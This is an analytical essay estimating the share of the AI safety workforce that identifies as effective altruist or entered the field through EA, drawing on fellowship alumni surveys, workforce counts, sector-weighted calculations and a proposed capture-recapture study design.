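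The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay estimates that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. One commenter noted that MATS claimed 446 alumni when Clay had found 218, and suspected that many of the others had left AI safety and no longer thought MATS worth listing. If so, the 80% figure is too high. Including current participants, who are all doing AI safety work by definition, would also inflate it.

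A comparison with McAleese's count suggests that the problem is serious. If 647 profiles are a third to a half of the total, the nine programmes have had about 1,300 to 1,900 participants. If 80% of them worked in AI safety, that would be 1,000 to 1,550 people, which is nearly all, or more than all, of the 1,100 McAleese counted in the whole field. The 80% figure therefore can't hold for all alumni under counting rules similar to McAleese's.

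Applied only to the profiles that Clay found, it gives about 520 people, still nearly half of 1,100. Some of them must be doctoral students, academics or others whom McAleese's count misses. Even allowing generously for that, fellowship alumni are a large part of the workforce, and a question about effective altruism on a few application forms would reach many of its newer members.

### What the programmes report

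MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed its first four cohorts and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. MATS reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work. This combines 49% who had a job or internship in alignment with 29% who were researching it independently, so only about half clearly had a position. One respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

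The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. If none of those 85 worked on alignment, the share of all alumni who did would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. People who have left the field are less likely to reply, so the true share is more likely to be below the 78% found among respondents than above it.

The respondents also classified their own work. Three alumni chose "capabilities", two of them after the main survey. One of the three described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was working on startups meant to help AI safety. A postdoctoral researcher working on other topics reported thinking about alignment in their spare time.

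MATS's recent figures are higher and cover more people. According to its call for applications for autumn 2026, more than 500 researchers have taken part so far. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. The summer 2026 call gave the same 80% figure for all alumni. MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but according to an analysis of that survey, it was opt-in and skewed towards engaged and successful people.

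Other programmes disclose less. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None of the 17 had compared its participants with rejected applicants.

| Programme | Published outcome | Number of people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Not given |
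| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | 80% work in AI safety or security | Not given |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% do alignment work | 72 |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% success rate among alumni | 83 |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | Not given |

LASR's figure appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's appears only in an appeal for donations. Both organisations have good reason to choose a flattering definition in those settings. BlueDot does not define "impactful role". After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which runs boot camps, published its own impact assessment with a response rate and an attempt to adjust for people who had not replied.

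Thomas-Walters was mainly concerned with whether programmes cause people to enter the field. Of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024, 30% would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might have found safety jobs anyway. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, by checking who works full time on AI safety eighteen months later. MATS has suitable applicants for this comparison. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications, made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Programmes would have to pool their data, since most cohorts are too small to show a clear difference.

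Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme deliberately picks the strongest applicants and aims to speed up their careers rather than to be their only route to a job. A list of MATS alumni therefore shows who passed through the programme on the way into the field, but not whether they entered because of it.

### What the 2026 intake implies

The hiring review's forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 completed fellowships in 2026 is about twice McAleese's estimate of the entire 2025 workforce, so the proportion of fellows who stay matters a great deal.

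Many of these fellows were not training full time. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and Kidd planned for 120 fellows in each of the winter and summer cohorts. If the autumn cohort was the same size, MATS accounts for 360 people, or 14% to 18% of the forecast. According to a comment on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, SPAR was able to take about 300 people in a single batch because it is remote, pays no stipend and accepts part-timers. Some SPAR participants will have gone back to a degree or an unrelated job.

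The number of new workers is the number of completed fellowships, times the share that are somebody's first, times the share of first-time fellows who go on to full-time safety work. Counting only first fellowships keeps a person who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn from appearing twice. The calculation needs some assumptions:

- There are 2,000 to 2,500 completions, as forecast.
- Either 12% or 25% of fellows have done a fellowship before. Clay's data give 12%. The higher figure comes from MATS, where 15% had done a different fellowship and, according to a comment on Clay's post, about 10% of each cohort had already done MATS.
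- Placement is 80%, as Clay and MATS report, or 50%, close to the share of MATS respondents with a job or internship in 2024, or 25%, borrowed from BlueDot as a low case.
- Nobody who is placed already worked in the field, and nobody leaves during the year.

| Placement rate | New workers if 12% are repeat fellows | New workers if 25% are repeat fellows | Growth from 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,410 to 1,760 | 1,200 to 1,500 | 109% to 160% |
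| 50% | 880 to 1,100 | 750 to 940 | 68% to 100% |
| 25% | 440 to 550 | 375 to 470 | 34% to 50% |

Corrected for missed organisations, McAleese's counts imply growth of 26% to 44% a year, or about 290 to 480 people on a base of 1,100. Only the bottom row of the table comes close to this. If the field grew at its earlier pace in 2026 and every new worker came through a fellowship, between 13% and 32% of first-time fellows would find work in the field. If a tenth of the existing workforce were also replaced, the share would rise to between 18% and 39%. Recruits who had never done a fellowship would lower it.

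The field may have grown faster in 2026 than before. Some fellows also go to places that McAleese hardly counts, such as doctoral programmes, and others take a while to settle into a job. Kidd says that MATS's most important results, including senior placements and new organisations, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, so part of the 2026 intake won't show up in any count until 2027 or 2028.

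The older placement rates may also not hold for newer fellows. MATS's 80% placement rate covers perhaps 250 people who finished before 2025, when far fewer fellows were looking for work. The hiring review found that organisations were short of experienced researchers who could supervise juniors, and several readers of Thomas-Walters's audit wondered whether the field lacked people or lacked organisations able to employ them. If the number of jobs is the limit, doubling the number of fellows would halve the placement rate and leave the field the same size.

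Even on the lowest row's figures, 375 to 550 newcomers would join a workforce of 1,100, so between a quarter and a third of the people working in AI safety at the end of the year would have joined that year. Even if nobody changed their views, a survey of the field's ties to effective altruism could therefore be out of date within two or three years.

### What programmes record about effective altruism

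Training programmes publish very little about how their participants came to AI safety. No major programme seems to report the share who had been in an EA group, taken an EA course or attended an EA conference before they applied.

MATS's application form comes closest to recording how people enter AI safety. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants about their previous AI safety courses, research programmes and organisations, and how long they had been involved, according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* The analysis mentions no question about effective altruism. A fault in the form also swapped the panels for courses and research programmes, which made many of the details unreliable. Without that fault, somebody could have judged which of the named courses and organisations had links to effective altruism.

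The same analysis gives some evidence on whether insiders have an advantage. Applicants whom mentors ranked for a place had ticked barely more kinds of past involvement than the others. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher count than a randomly chosen unranked one 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Applicants' opinions mattered more. On the form, they put AI risks in order, and the result was compared with a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants closest to that ordering, but only 3.8% of the fifth furthest from it. Someone could learn the ordering from an EA reading group, but also from a BlueDot course or a few weeks of reading alone.

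BlueDot has taught many beginners, so its records could be especially informative, but its headline result is about jobs. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run its AI Safety Fundamentals course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a survey, connected with an earlier version of the course, that asked 61 people about their next steps. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding. The results do not show where their interest had come from.

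Like Bernardi, an outside assessment of AI Safety Camp warns that participants who seem to have entered the field because of the camp may not have needed it, since they already cared about AI safety when they applied. A programme's name is therefore the wrong thing to record in a study of entry through EA, because the decisive contact often came earlier, perhaps in an EA group.

The best figure on earlier contact is rough and comes from a survey in early 2021. AI Safety Support ran the survey for people interested in the field and spread it as widely as it could. The organiser later estimated, from when replies arrived, that about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Respondents were mostly people hoping to enter the field, and the estimate shows where they saw the survey, not where they first heard of AI risk. Still, it suggests that one YouTube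 channel could reach about as many would-be entrants as all the other outlets AI Safety Support used combined.

More data exist but are not public. The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of research hackathons, offered to share anonymised answers from a survey of 70 people on which arguments about AI risk had persuaded them. Kairos, which supports AI safety student groups, is building a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to be included. The field has no census, but Kidd has suggested a database that would come close, covering everyone working in AI safety and how each person entered the field.

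The value of this record would depend on what programmes ask applicants. Many organisations ask how applicants heard about them, which is useful for advertising but not for tracing how people entered the field. Suppose an engineer took an introductory EA course in 2022, forgot about it, and applied to a fellowship in 2026 after a colleague posted the link on LinkedIn. He would answer "LinkedIn". To find out about the EA course, the programme would have to ask whether he had ever taken part in an EA group, course or event. To learn whether the course mattered, it would also have to ask what first made him take AI risk seriously.

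Histories of the field often do not distinguish effective altruism from AI safety. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, credits "the EA/AIS community" with recruiting talent for the field. Treating the two as one group may be fair for the early years, but it assumes an answer to the question of how far they overlap.

### From EA groups to AI safety groups on campus

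The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups are "often displacing EA groups" on university campuses. He mentions this in one sentence, as an example of AI safety becoming a field with its own institutions, and gives no numbers. The remark deserves some weight because he is well placed to notice such a change and it does not flatter his movement. But "often" could mean a dozen universities or most of them, and he also writes that the EA movement as a whole is still growing.

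Other evidence suggests the same shift but doesn't measure it. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who described the 2023 survey of influences also thinks that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. Thomas-Walters reports that Kairos has raised $50 million, based on what Kairos itself called a shallow retrospective covering around 80 people. This shows that funders believe in the new AI safety groups, but EA groups could be growing alongside them.

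"Displacing" can also describe different events. At one university, a new AI safety club may attract computer science students who would never have gone to a talk on charity. At another, the organisers of the EA group may decide that AI matters most, start an AI safety group and let the old one lapse. Suppose four students a year went from the EA group into safety fellowships, and four a year now go from its successor, which has the same organisers and much the same reading. A form that asks about EA groups would show EA entry falling from four to zero, although little had changed except the group's name and the loss of the sessions on malaria and factory farming.

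Separating these cases would require a list of AI safety and EA groups at the same universities, with each group's attendance for every year since about 2020 and the names of those who founded the newer ones. Any change in which groups students join would affect the workforce only after a delay. Open Philanthropy's 2020 respondents usually came to its advisers' attention two to four years after first contact. At that pace, students who joined an AI safety group instead of an EA group in 2025 would mostly start work between 2027 and 2029.

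## Estimating the effective-altruist share

Nobody has asked a representative sample of AI safety workers whether they call themselves effective altruists or how they came to the work. An estimate of effective altruists' share therefore has to combine workforce counts with surveys that give partial evidence about the people in the field.

| Source | What it covers | Total | Evidence about EA |
|---|---|---|---|
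| Hilton, August 2022 | People working directly on existential risk from AI | 300 | None, though Hilton thought the field was a subset of EA |
| McAleese, September 2022 | FTEs at listed organisations, plus independents | 363, published as 400 | None |
| Hilton, December 2022 | FTEs, averaged from three methods | 400 | None |
| McAleese, September 2025 | FTEs at listed organisations | 1,093, published as 1,100 | None |
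| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | People working on major AI risks | "A few thousand" | None |
| Olson, March 2026 | Safety staff at four AI companies | About 373 | None |
| Conference papers, 2026 | Safety papers at two machine learning conferences | 999 | About 16% had links to known safety organisations, programmes or funders, not all of them EA |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Invited people in several longtermist fields | 217 replies | 45% to 50% of top influences were EA-related, but most invitees already knew EA |
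| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | People in or near AI safety | 329 replies | 25% named university groups as a top influence, and 20% named 80,000 Hours |
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | Alignment researchers | About 125 replies | Apparently no question about it |
| EA Survey, 2019 | Highly engaged effective altruists | About 2,360 | About 430 said they worked on AI, some of them part time |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Anyone involved in EA | 2,078 replies | Suggests 220 to 570 highly engaged people working full time on AI |

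Dividing one row by another can easily give a wrong share. The 2019 figure of 430, also cited as 450, is larger than any of the 2022 totals for the whole field, so dividing it by one of them would give a share above 100%.

### A weighted average by type of employer

A safer method is to split the field into sectors, estimate the effective-altruist share of each, and average those shares, weighted by sector size. The overall share is S = Σnₖsₖ ÷ Σnₖ, where nₖ is the number of FTEs in sector k and sₖ is the effective-altruist share there. This still involves guessing, but someone who knows one sector well can correct the guess for it without changing the others.

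McAleese's 2025 tables, with the double entry for Apart Research corrected, supply the sizes.

| Sector | FTEs | Share of the field | Largest employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 585 | 54% | Centre for the Governance of AI (40), METR (31), Apart Research (30) |
| Universities | 189 | 17% | Leverhulme Centre (25), CSET (20), Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| Companies | 183 | 17% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (40), Goodfire (29) |
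| Government bodies | 136 | 12% | UK AI Security Institute (75), European AI Office (50) |

Some organisations could go in more than one row. CSET is a think tank but belongs to Georgetown University, so it is in the university row. Two Chinese bodies, with 15 FTEs between them, are in the nonprofit row, although they may be closer to the state. Moving them to the government row would change the middle estimate below by only half a percentage point.

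Estimates of effective altruists' share of the AI safety workforce are much harder to find than estimates of its size. The only published estimates by type of employer seem to be in Ben West's comment on Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), a memo by the director of 80,000 Hours' web programme. West wrote that trust and safety teams at the leading AI companies, which deal with abuse of the companies' products, usually seemed to be less than 25% effective altruists, and that the share was over 80% at the scrappiest and least glamorous safety projects West had worked on.

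These figures are one person's impressions, and neither describes a whole sector. McAleese's count probably leaves out most trust and safety staff, and the projects West joined are unlikely to be typical of nonprofits. Still, the two figures suggest that the share varies widely between employers, so a single guess for the whole field would hide that variation.

Every sector share in the next table is an assumption. The middle case assumes that 45% of people at nonprofits identify as effective altruists, far below West's 80%, because the sector includes groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute that did not grow out of effective altruism. It assumes 25% for companies. Alignment teams probably have more effective altruists than trust and safety teams do, but the sector also includes start-ups that sell security or interpretability tools. Universities and government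 bodies get lower figures because they recruit largely through academic and civil service channels. There are no data to support the exact university or government figures.

| Sector | Identification: low | Middle | High | Entry: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits (assumed) | 25% | 45% | 65% | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Universities (assumed) | 5% | 15% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
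| Companies (assumed) | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Government bodies (assumed) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Whole field (calculated)** | **17%** | **32%** | **50%** | **28%** | **49%** | **70%** |
| FTEs this represents | 181 | 351 | 544 | 303 | 537 | 765 |

The middle estimate is that 32% of the people at these organisations would call themselves effective altruists. The calculation is (585 × 0.45 + 189 × 0.15 + 183 × 0.25 + 136 × 0.10) ÷ 1,093, or 351 ÷ 1,093. About half would have come to AI safety through EA.

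The low and high cases assume that the guesses for all four sectors are wrong in the same direction, which is plausible because one person's guesses are likely to share a bias.

The assumed share of effective altruists at nonprofits affects the overall estimate most, because nonprofits employ more than half of the people counted. Raising that share by ten percentage points raises the estimate by more than five points, while the same change for government bodies raises it by little more than one. Surveying nonprofits would therefore improve the estimate more than surveying any other single sector.

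The EA Survey offers a check that does not use the sector shares. Its 2024 results suggest that between 220 and 570 highly engaged effective altruists worked full time on AI, or 20% to 52% of 1,093. This is very close to the 17% to 50% from the weighted average. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey range also depends on guesses, but the survey would have given good reason to doubt a weighted average of 5% or 90%.

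Replacing McAleese's figures for the largest companies with Olson's 373 raises the company sector from 183 FTEs to 451, but it lowers the middle estimate of the share who identify as effective altruists only from 32% to 31%. The change is small because the assumed share for companies is close to the average for the field.

### If the field has a few thousand people

McAleese's count covers organisations that work openly on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a similar figure of 2,000 to 3,500 full-time workers in 2025, but an automated check on the site rated that claim only partly supported. The figure isn't independent support for the 80,000 Hours estimate, because the source described in the check uses the same phrase, "a few thousand people".

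If the true number of AI safety workers is 3,000, there are 1,907 more than McAleese counted. These additional workers probably have fewer ties to EA than the people already counted, because they would mostly work at universities, companies and government offices that do not describe themselves as AI safety organisations. Including them would therefore probably lower the share of effective altruists. If they instead resemble the people already counted, the share stays the same.

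| | Identification: low | Middle | High | Entry: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share among the 1,907 extra workers (assumed) | 2% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Share of a field of 3,000 (calculated) | 7% | 18% | 31% | 13% | 27% | 45% |

When the field is defined more broadly, the middle estimate for identification falls from 32% to 18%, although the number of effective altruists rises from 351 to 542. Two people who put the share at a third and at less than a fifth may therefore agree about which individuals are effective altruists, and disagree only about whether the field includes people such as a university researcher who makes language models harder to trick but has never called this AI safety.

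The EA Survey fits the lower half of this range better. The survey figures of 220 to 570 people would be 7% to 19% of a workforce of 3,000. The high case requires about 925 self-described effective altruists, so the survey figures would have to leave out several hundred of them.

### Why entry and identification come apart

In the middle case for the smaller field, 537 people came to AI safety through EA, but only 351 call themselves effective altruists. The gap results from the assumptions, but people close to the movement also describe a shift away from the label. An essay cross-posted to the EA Forum reports, without giving figures, a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify as effective altruists and now identify solely as people working on AI safety.

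MacAskill has met the same attitude among people at Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, and others deeply involved in AI safety, who regard effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that led them to the right problem and has served its purpose. Responding to MacAskill, Claire Zabel wrote that most of the movement's "intellectual core" still held EA values and still worked on AI risk for EA reasons, but no longer saw the movement as the way to act on those values. Such people might answer no to "Are you an effective altruist?" and yes to a question about whether they try to do the most good they can with their careers. A survey with only the first question would miss this continuity in values and motives, which Zabel thinks is the important part.

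Other people may consider themselves effective altruists but not say so publicly. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that much of the movement "isn't speaking up" while the Trump administration and the media single out EA and AI safety. Such people might still identify as effective altruists in an anonymous survey, so public profiles and interviews would give a lower share than the survey.

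Public statements can be an unreliable guide to a company's effective-altruist share, as in Anthropic's case. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she did not identify with the terminology of effective altruism and thought it a bit outdated. Readers on the EA Forum doubted this, partly because her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders. An Anthropic employee replied that they identified as an effective altruist, as did many colleagues they knew. The employee thought the company was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, but far less than EA organisations were. Neither statement is enough to estimate the company's share.

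A growing number of workers have never identified as effective altruists. In June 2022 Zabel recommended that people recruiting for work on existential risk talk more about the risk itself and less about effective altruism. MacAskill thinks this may have been good advice at the time but the field has since taken it too far, and Zabel agrees. Students recruited this way may never hear the arguments described as effective altruism, which immediately makes them less likely to identify with it, whatever the effect on entry into the field.

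Some people start working on AI safety first, meet effective altruists through their jobs and later adopt the label. They count under identification but not entry, so the 351 include some people who are not among the 537.

### The "EA-adjacent" list

A well-known argument for a high share rests on a list of 13 people that Caleb Parikh gave in a comment on Koehler's memo. They all influence how AI develops, had posted or commented on the EA Forum, and were in Parikh's view "at the very least EA-adjacent". They include Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes, Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Parikh thought the vast majority of people doing top-tier AI safety work were roughly effective altruists. MacAskill then quoted the list to argue that people with an EA outlook tend to be far more effective in AI safety than others.

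Parikh acknowledged "definitely some selection bias", because many of Parikh's acquaintances were effective altruists, and said that some of the people listed would not identify with EA. That didn't matter to Parikh's argument, which was about values such as impartiality and sensitivity to scale. MacAskill's quotation begins after the remark about selection bias.

Parikh described the group partly as people who had posted on the EA Forum, so the list can't show how common ties to EA are among influential people in general. Well-known researchers also tend to be senior. Many started when effective altruists and rationalists made up most of the people interested in the problem, so a list of them partly describes the field as it was ten years ago. Parikh acknowledged this possibility, writing that early EA might have attracted such people and later lost its ability to do so.

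Estimating the share from a field's famous members alone can produce a large error. Suppose a field has 1,000 workers, 50 of them famous. If 40 of the famous workers and a quarter of the other 950 are effective altruists, the true share is about 28%, but an estimate based only on the famous workers would be 80%.

Other commenters objected to Parikh's view of who matters. One thought the people who shape AI most are those who build the models at the leading companies, and doubted that almost all of them held EA values. Another, David T, thought Parikh's argument was circular. If "top-tier" work means research at small institutes that try to prevent an AI catastrophe, most of the staff will agree with effective altruism, because the movement prioritized those institutes and sent people to them. David T suspected that very few of the people researching cultural bias or job losses were effective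 altruists, but that Parikh would not call their work top-tier.

Parikh replied that the claim was about the areas Parikh considered most important. The claim is believable for those areas, and it fits the assumption that the share is highest at nonprofits. But it describes a group Parikh selected, and 13 people are about 1% of McAleese's total.

### Testing the public claims

In a 2022 comment, Hilton thought that a count limited to existential risk probably covered "a strict subset" of effective altruists. If all 363 FTEs in McAleese's 2022 table were effective altruists and none had left, they would make up 33% of the 2025 workforce. The middle estimate is that 49% of that workforce, or 537 FTEs, entered through EA. To reach that figure, about a quarter of the 730 FTEs added since 2022 would also have had to come through EA. That is possible, so the 2025 estimate does not rule out Hilton's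 claim. But the 2022 table missed some organisations, and the true total that year may have been as high as 630. If all 630 had come through EA and stayed, there would be more EA entrants than in the middle estimate.

Claims that cover both effective altruists and rationalists are easier to defend. MacAskill recalls that the two groups did almost all of the early alignment work. A commenter who had belonged to a university AI safety group thought that almost everyone thinking about AI safety in 2022 had heard of it through one of the two movements. Someone who learned about AI risk from LessWrong and had no contact with an EA group would fit both statements, but might not count as having entered the field through EA. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* presents a similar history in diagrams, with a change around 2022 as the field grew. Its author asked readers not to take the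 diagrams too literally, and one reader asked what they were based on besides intuition.

In 2025 MacAskill wrote that AI safety had become its own field, with "its own momentum" and independent institutions. This fits the middle estimate, in which two thirds of the workforce do not call themselves effective altruists. It also fits McAleese's count, in which 29% of people work for companies and governments, which do not depend on EA donors to pay them. But the share of workers who are effective altruists does not show how much the field depends on the movement. Testing MacAskill's claim would require knowing how many people would still enter the field if EA groups and funders disappeared.

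In contrast, an anonymous commenter on Koehler's memo thought that many of the people others were "most excited about" in AI safety had come through EA, and that this had remained true even though there had been time for it to be proved wrong. Another commenter replied that a lot depended on how excited one was about people from outside EA who work at the AI companies, particularly Anthropic. Both comments are about the quality of particular workers, so a headcount cannot confirm or refute them.

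Claims about Anthropic are easier to check. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization". Even if all 570 people in the highest estimate from the EA Survey worked there, they would make up at most 11% of the more than 5,000 employees that Nolan reports, so the claim is almost certainly wrong about the workforce. It is more defensible about the founders, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a share of one's income. Torres mainly worries that the company's stock market listing will bring billions of dollars to EA, which could happen even if only a few very rich employees are effective altruists.

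Shultz also mentions newly rich employees who are only "EA-curious", a category that could include anyone who has read a book by Peter Singer.

A LessWrong commenter who had made spreadsheets of the field estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the safety workers in EA, weighted by talent. Its share by headcount must be much lower. McAleese counted 40 FTEs at Anthropic, and even if all of them were effective altruists, they would make up about a tenth of the 351 in the middle case. McAleese's figure is probably too low, but even with 130 safety staff, all of them effective altruists, Anthropic would employ 28% of the resulting total. The 55% estimate therefore requires rating Anthropic's staff as far more talented than effective altruists elsewhere. Another commenter doubted the estimate, especially if it included people in non-technical jobs.

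Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. In the middle case, AI companies employ 13% of the effective altruists in AI safety, or 27% using Olson's larger headcount. Most would therefore work elsewhere, but the movement could still have conflicts of interest.

Holly Elmore made a related complaint in reply to Koehler, calling EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". Elmore was worried about where newly trained people go, which a snapshot of the workforce can't show. If 100 people came through EA each year and 60 of them joined AI companies, Elmore would be right about the newcomers even if most effective altruists already in the field worked at nonprofits.

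### The funding share

Coefficient Giving provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, but philanthropy pays mainly for nonprofits and some university groups, while companies and governments pay their own staff. If the field spends $200 million a year, half of it from philanthropy, and one foundation gives 60% of that half, the foundation provides only 30% of the field's money. Funding shares also don't measure what staff believe, so Coefficient Giving's share of donations doesn't show that effective altruists make up most of the field, although people sometimes treat it as evidence that they do.

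The number of people a grant pays for also varies. A million dollars might support ten junior researchers at a nonprofit, or two senior engineers and their computing bill. Doubling the money for computing would raise the funder's share of spending without adding any workers.

Funding is still useful evidence of influence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other supporters of the movement. Some researchers suggested that this funding might have affected how its survey framed questions about existential risk. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, defended asking about such risks as one concern among several. The critics could be right or wrong about the framing regardless of how many people at AI Impacts are effective altruists.

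### A better study

A proper study would start by collecting names from staff pages, the bylines of safety papers and alumni lists of training programmes. It would then remove duplicates and apply a written definition to decide who works on AI safety and for how much of the week. CSET has done something similar for the much larger American workforce that develops AI. It trained a machine learning model to recognise AI development jobs, ran the model on job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, and used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people did such work. Safety jobs would be harder to recognise, because two people with the title "research engineer" at the same company may do different work.

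The organisers would then draw people at random from each sector and follow up until nearly all had answered. Three hundred replies from this sample would give a margin of error of only five or six percentage points, and would be more useful than a thousand replies to a link on the EA Forum.

The questionnaire would need to ask about identification and entry separately:

- Do you currently consider yourself an effective altruist?
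- Before your first paid job in AI safety, had you taken part in an EA group, course, conference or advising call, or read EA writing?
- Did any of these have a large influence on your decision to work on AI safety?

Without the third question, someone who went to one EA talk with no interest in EA would count as having entered through EA. The organisers should ask all three after the questions about the job and keep the answers anonymous. The invitation shouldn't mention effective altruism, because that could attract people with strong feelings about it.

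Public biographies could fill some of the gaps left by people who don't reply. A LessWrong commenter tried this informally with staff at METR. One had been a fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, another part of Stanford's EA group, and another chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. A third party could reasonably treat these as signs that someone came through EA or has ties to it, but a biography can't show whether the person accepts the label today.

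Even the best list will miss people, but comparing two lists made in different ways gives an estimate of how many. Suppose the whole field has N people, the first list has n₁, the second has n₂, and m people appear on both. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the first list should include about the same fraction of the second list (m ÷ n₂) as of the whole field (n₁ ÷ N). Rearranging gives N ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m.

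For example, if staff pages yield 900 names, a second list of paper authors and programme alumni has 400, and 120 people are on both lists, the field has about 900 × 400 ÷ 120 = 3,000 people. The two lists contain 1,180 different people, so about 1,820 are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful in AI safety, where somebody at a well-connected nonprofit may appear on a staff page, on several papers and in a fellowship's alumni directory, while a civil servant may appear in none of them. This makes m too large and the estimate of the field's size too small. If staff pages mainly listed nonprofit workers and the second list mainly academics, m would be too small and the estimate too large.

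Applying the formula separately to effective altruists and to everyone else reduces the problem and gives a better estimate of the share. The next table splits the same invented lists into these two groups.

| | First list | Second list | On both | Different people listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 400 | 150 | 75 | 475 | 800 |
| Everyone else | 500 | 250 | 45 | 705 | About 2,780 |
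| Sum of the two rows | 900 | 400 | 120 | 1,180 | About 3,580 |

Effective altruists are 40% of the people on the lists but only 22% of the estimated field, because the lists miss most of the others. The total also rises from 3,000 to about 3,580. In practice, the organisers could identify effective altruists only among the people they surveyed, so they would have to estimate the first two rows from the sample. The overlap of 45 in the second row would be especially uncertain. If the true figure were 30, there would be about 4,170 other workers, and effective altruists' share would fall to 16%.
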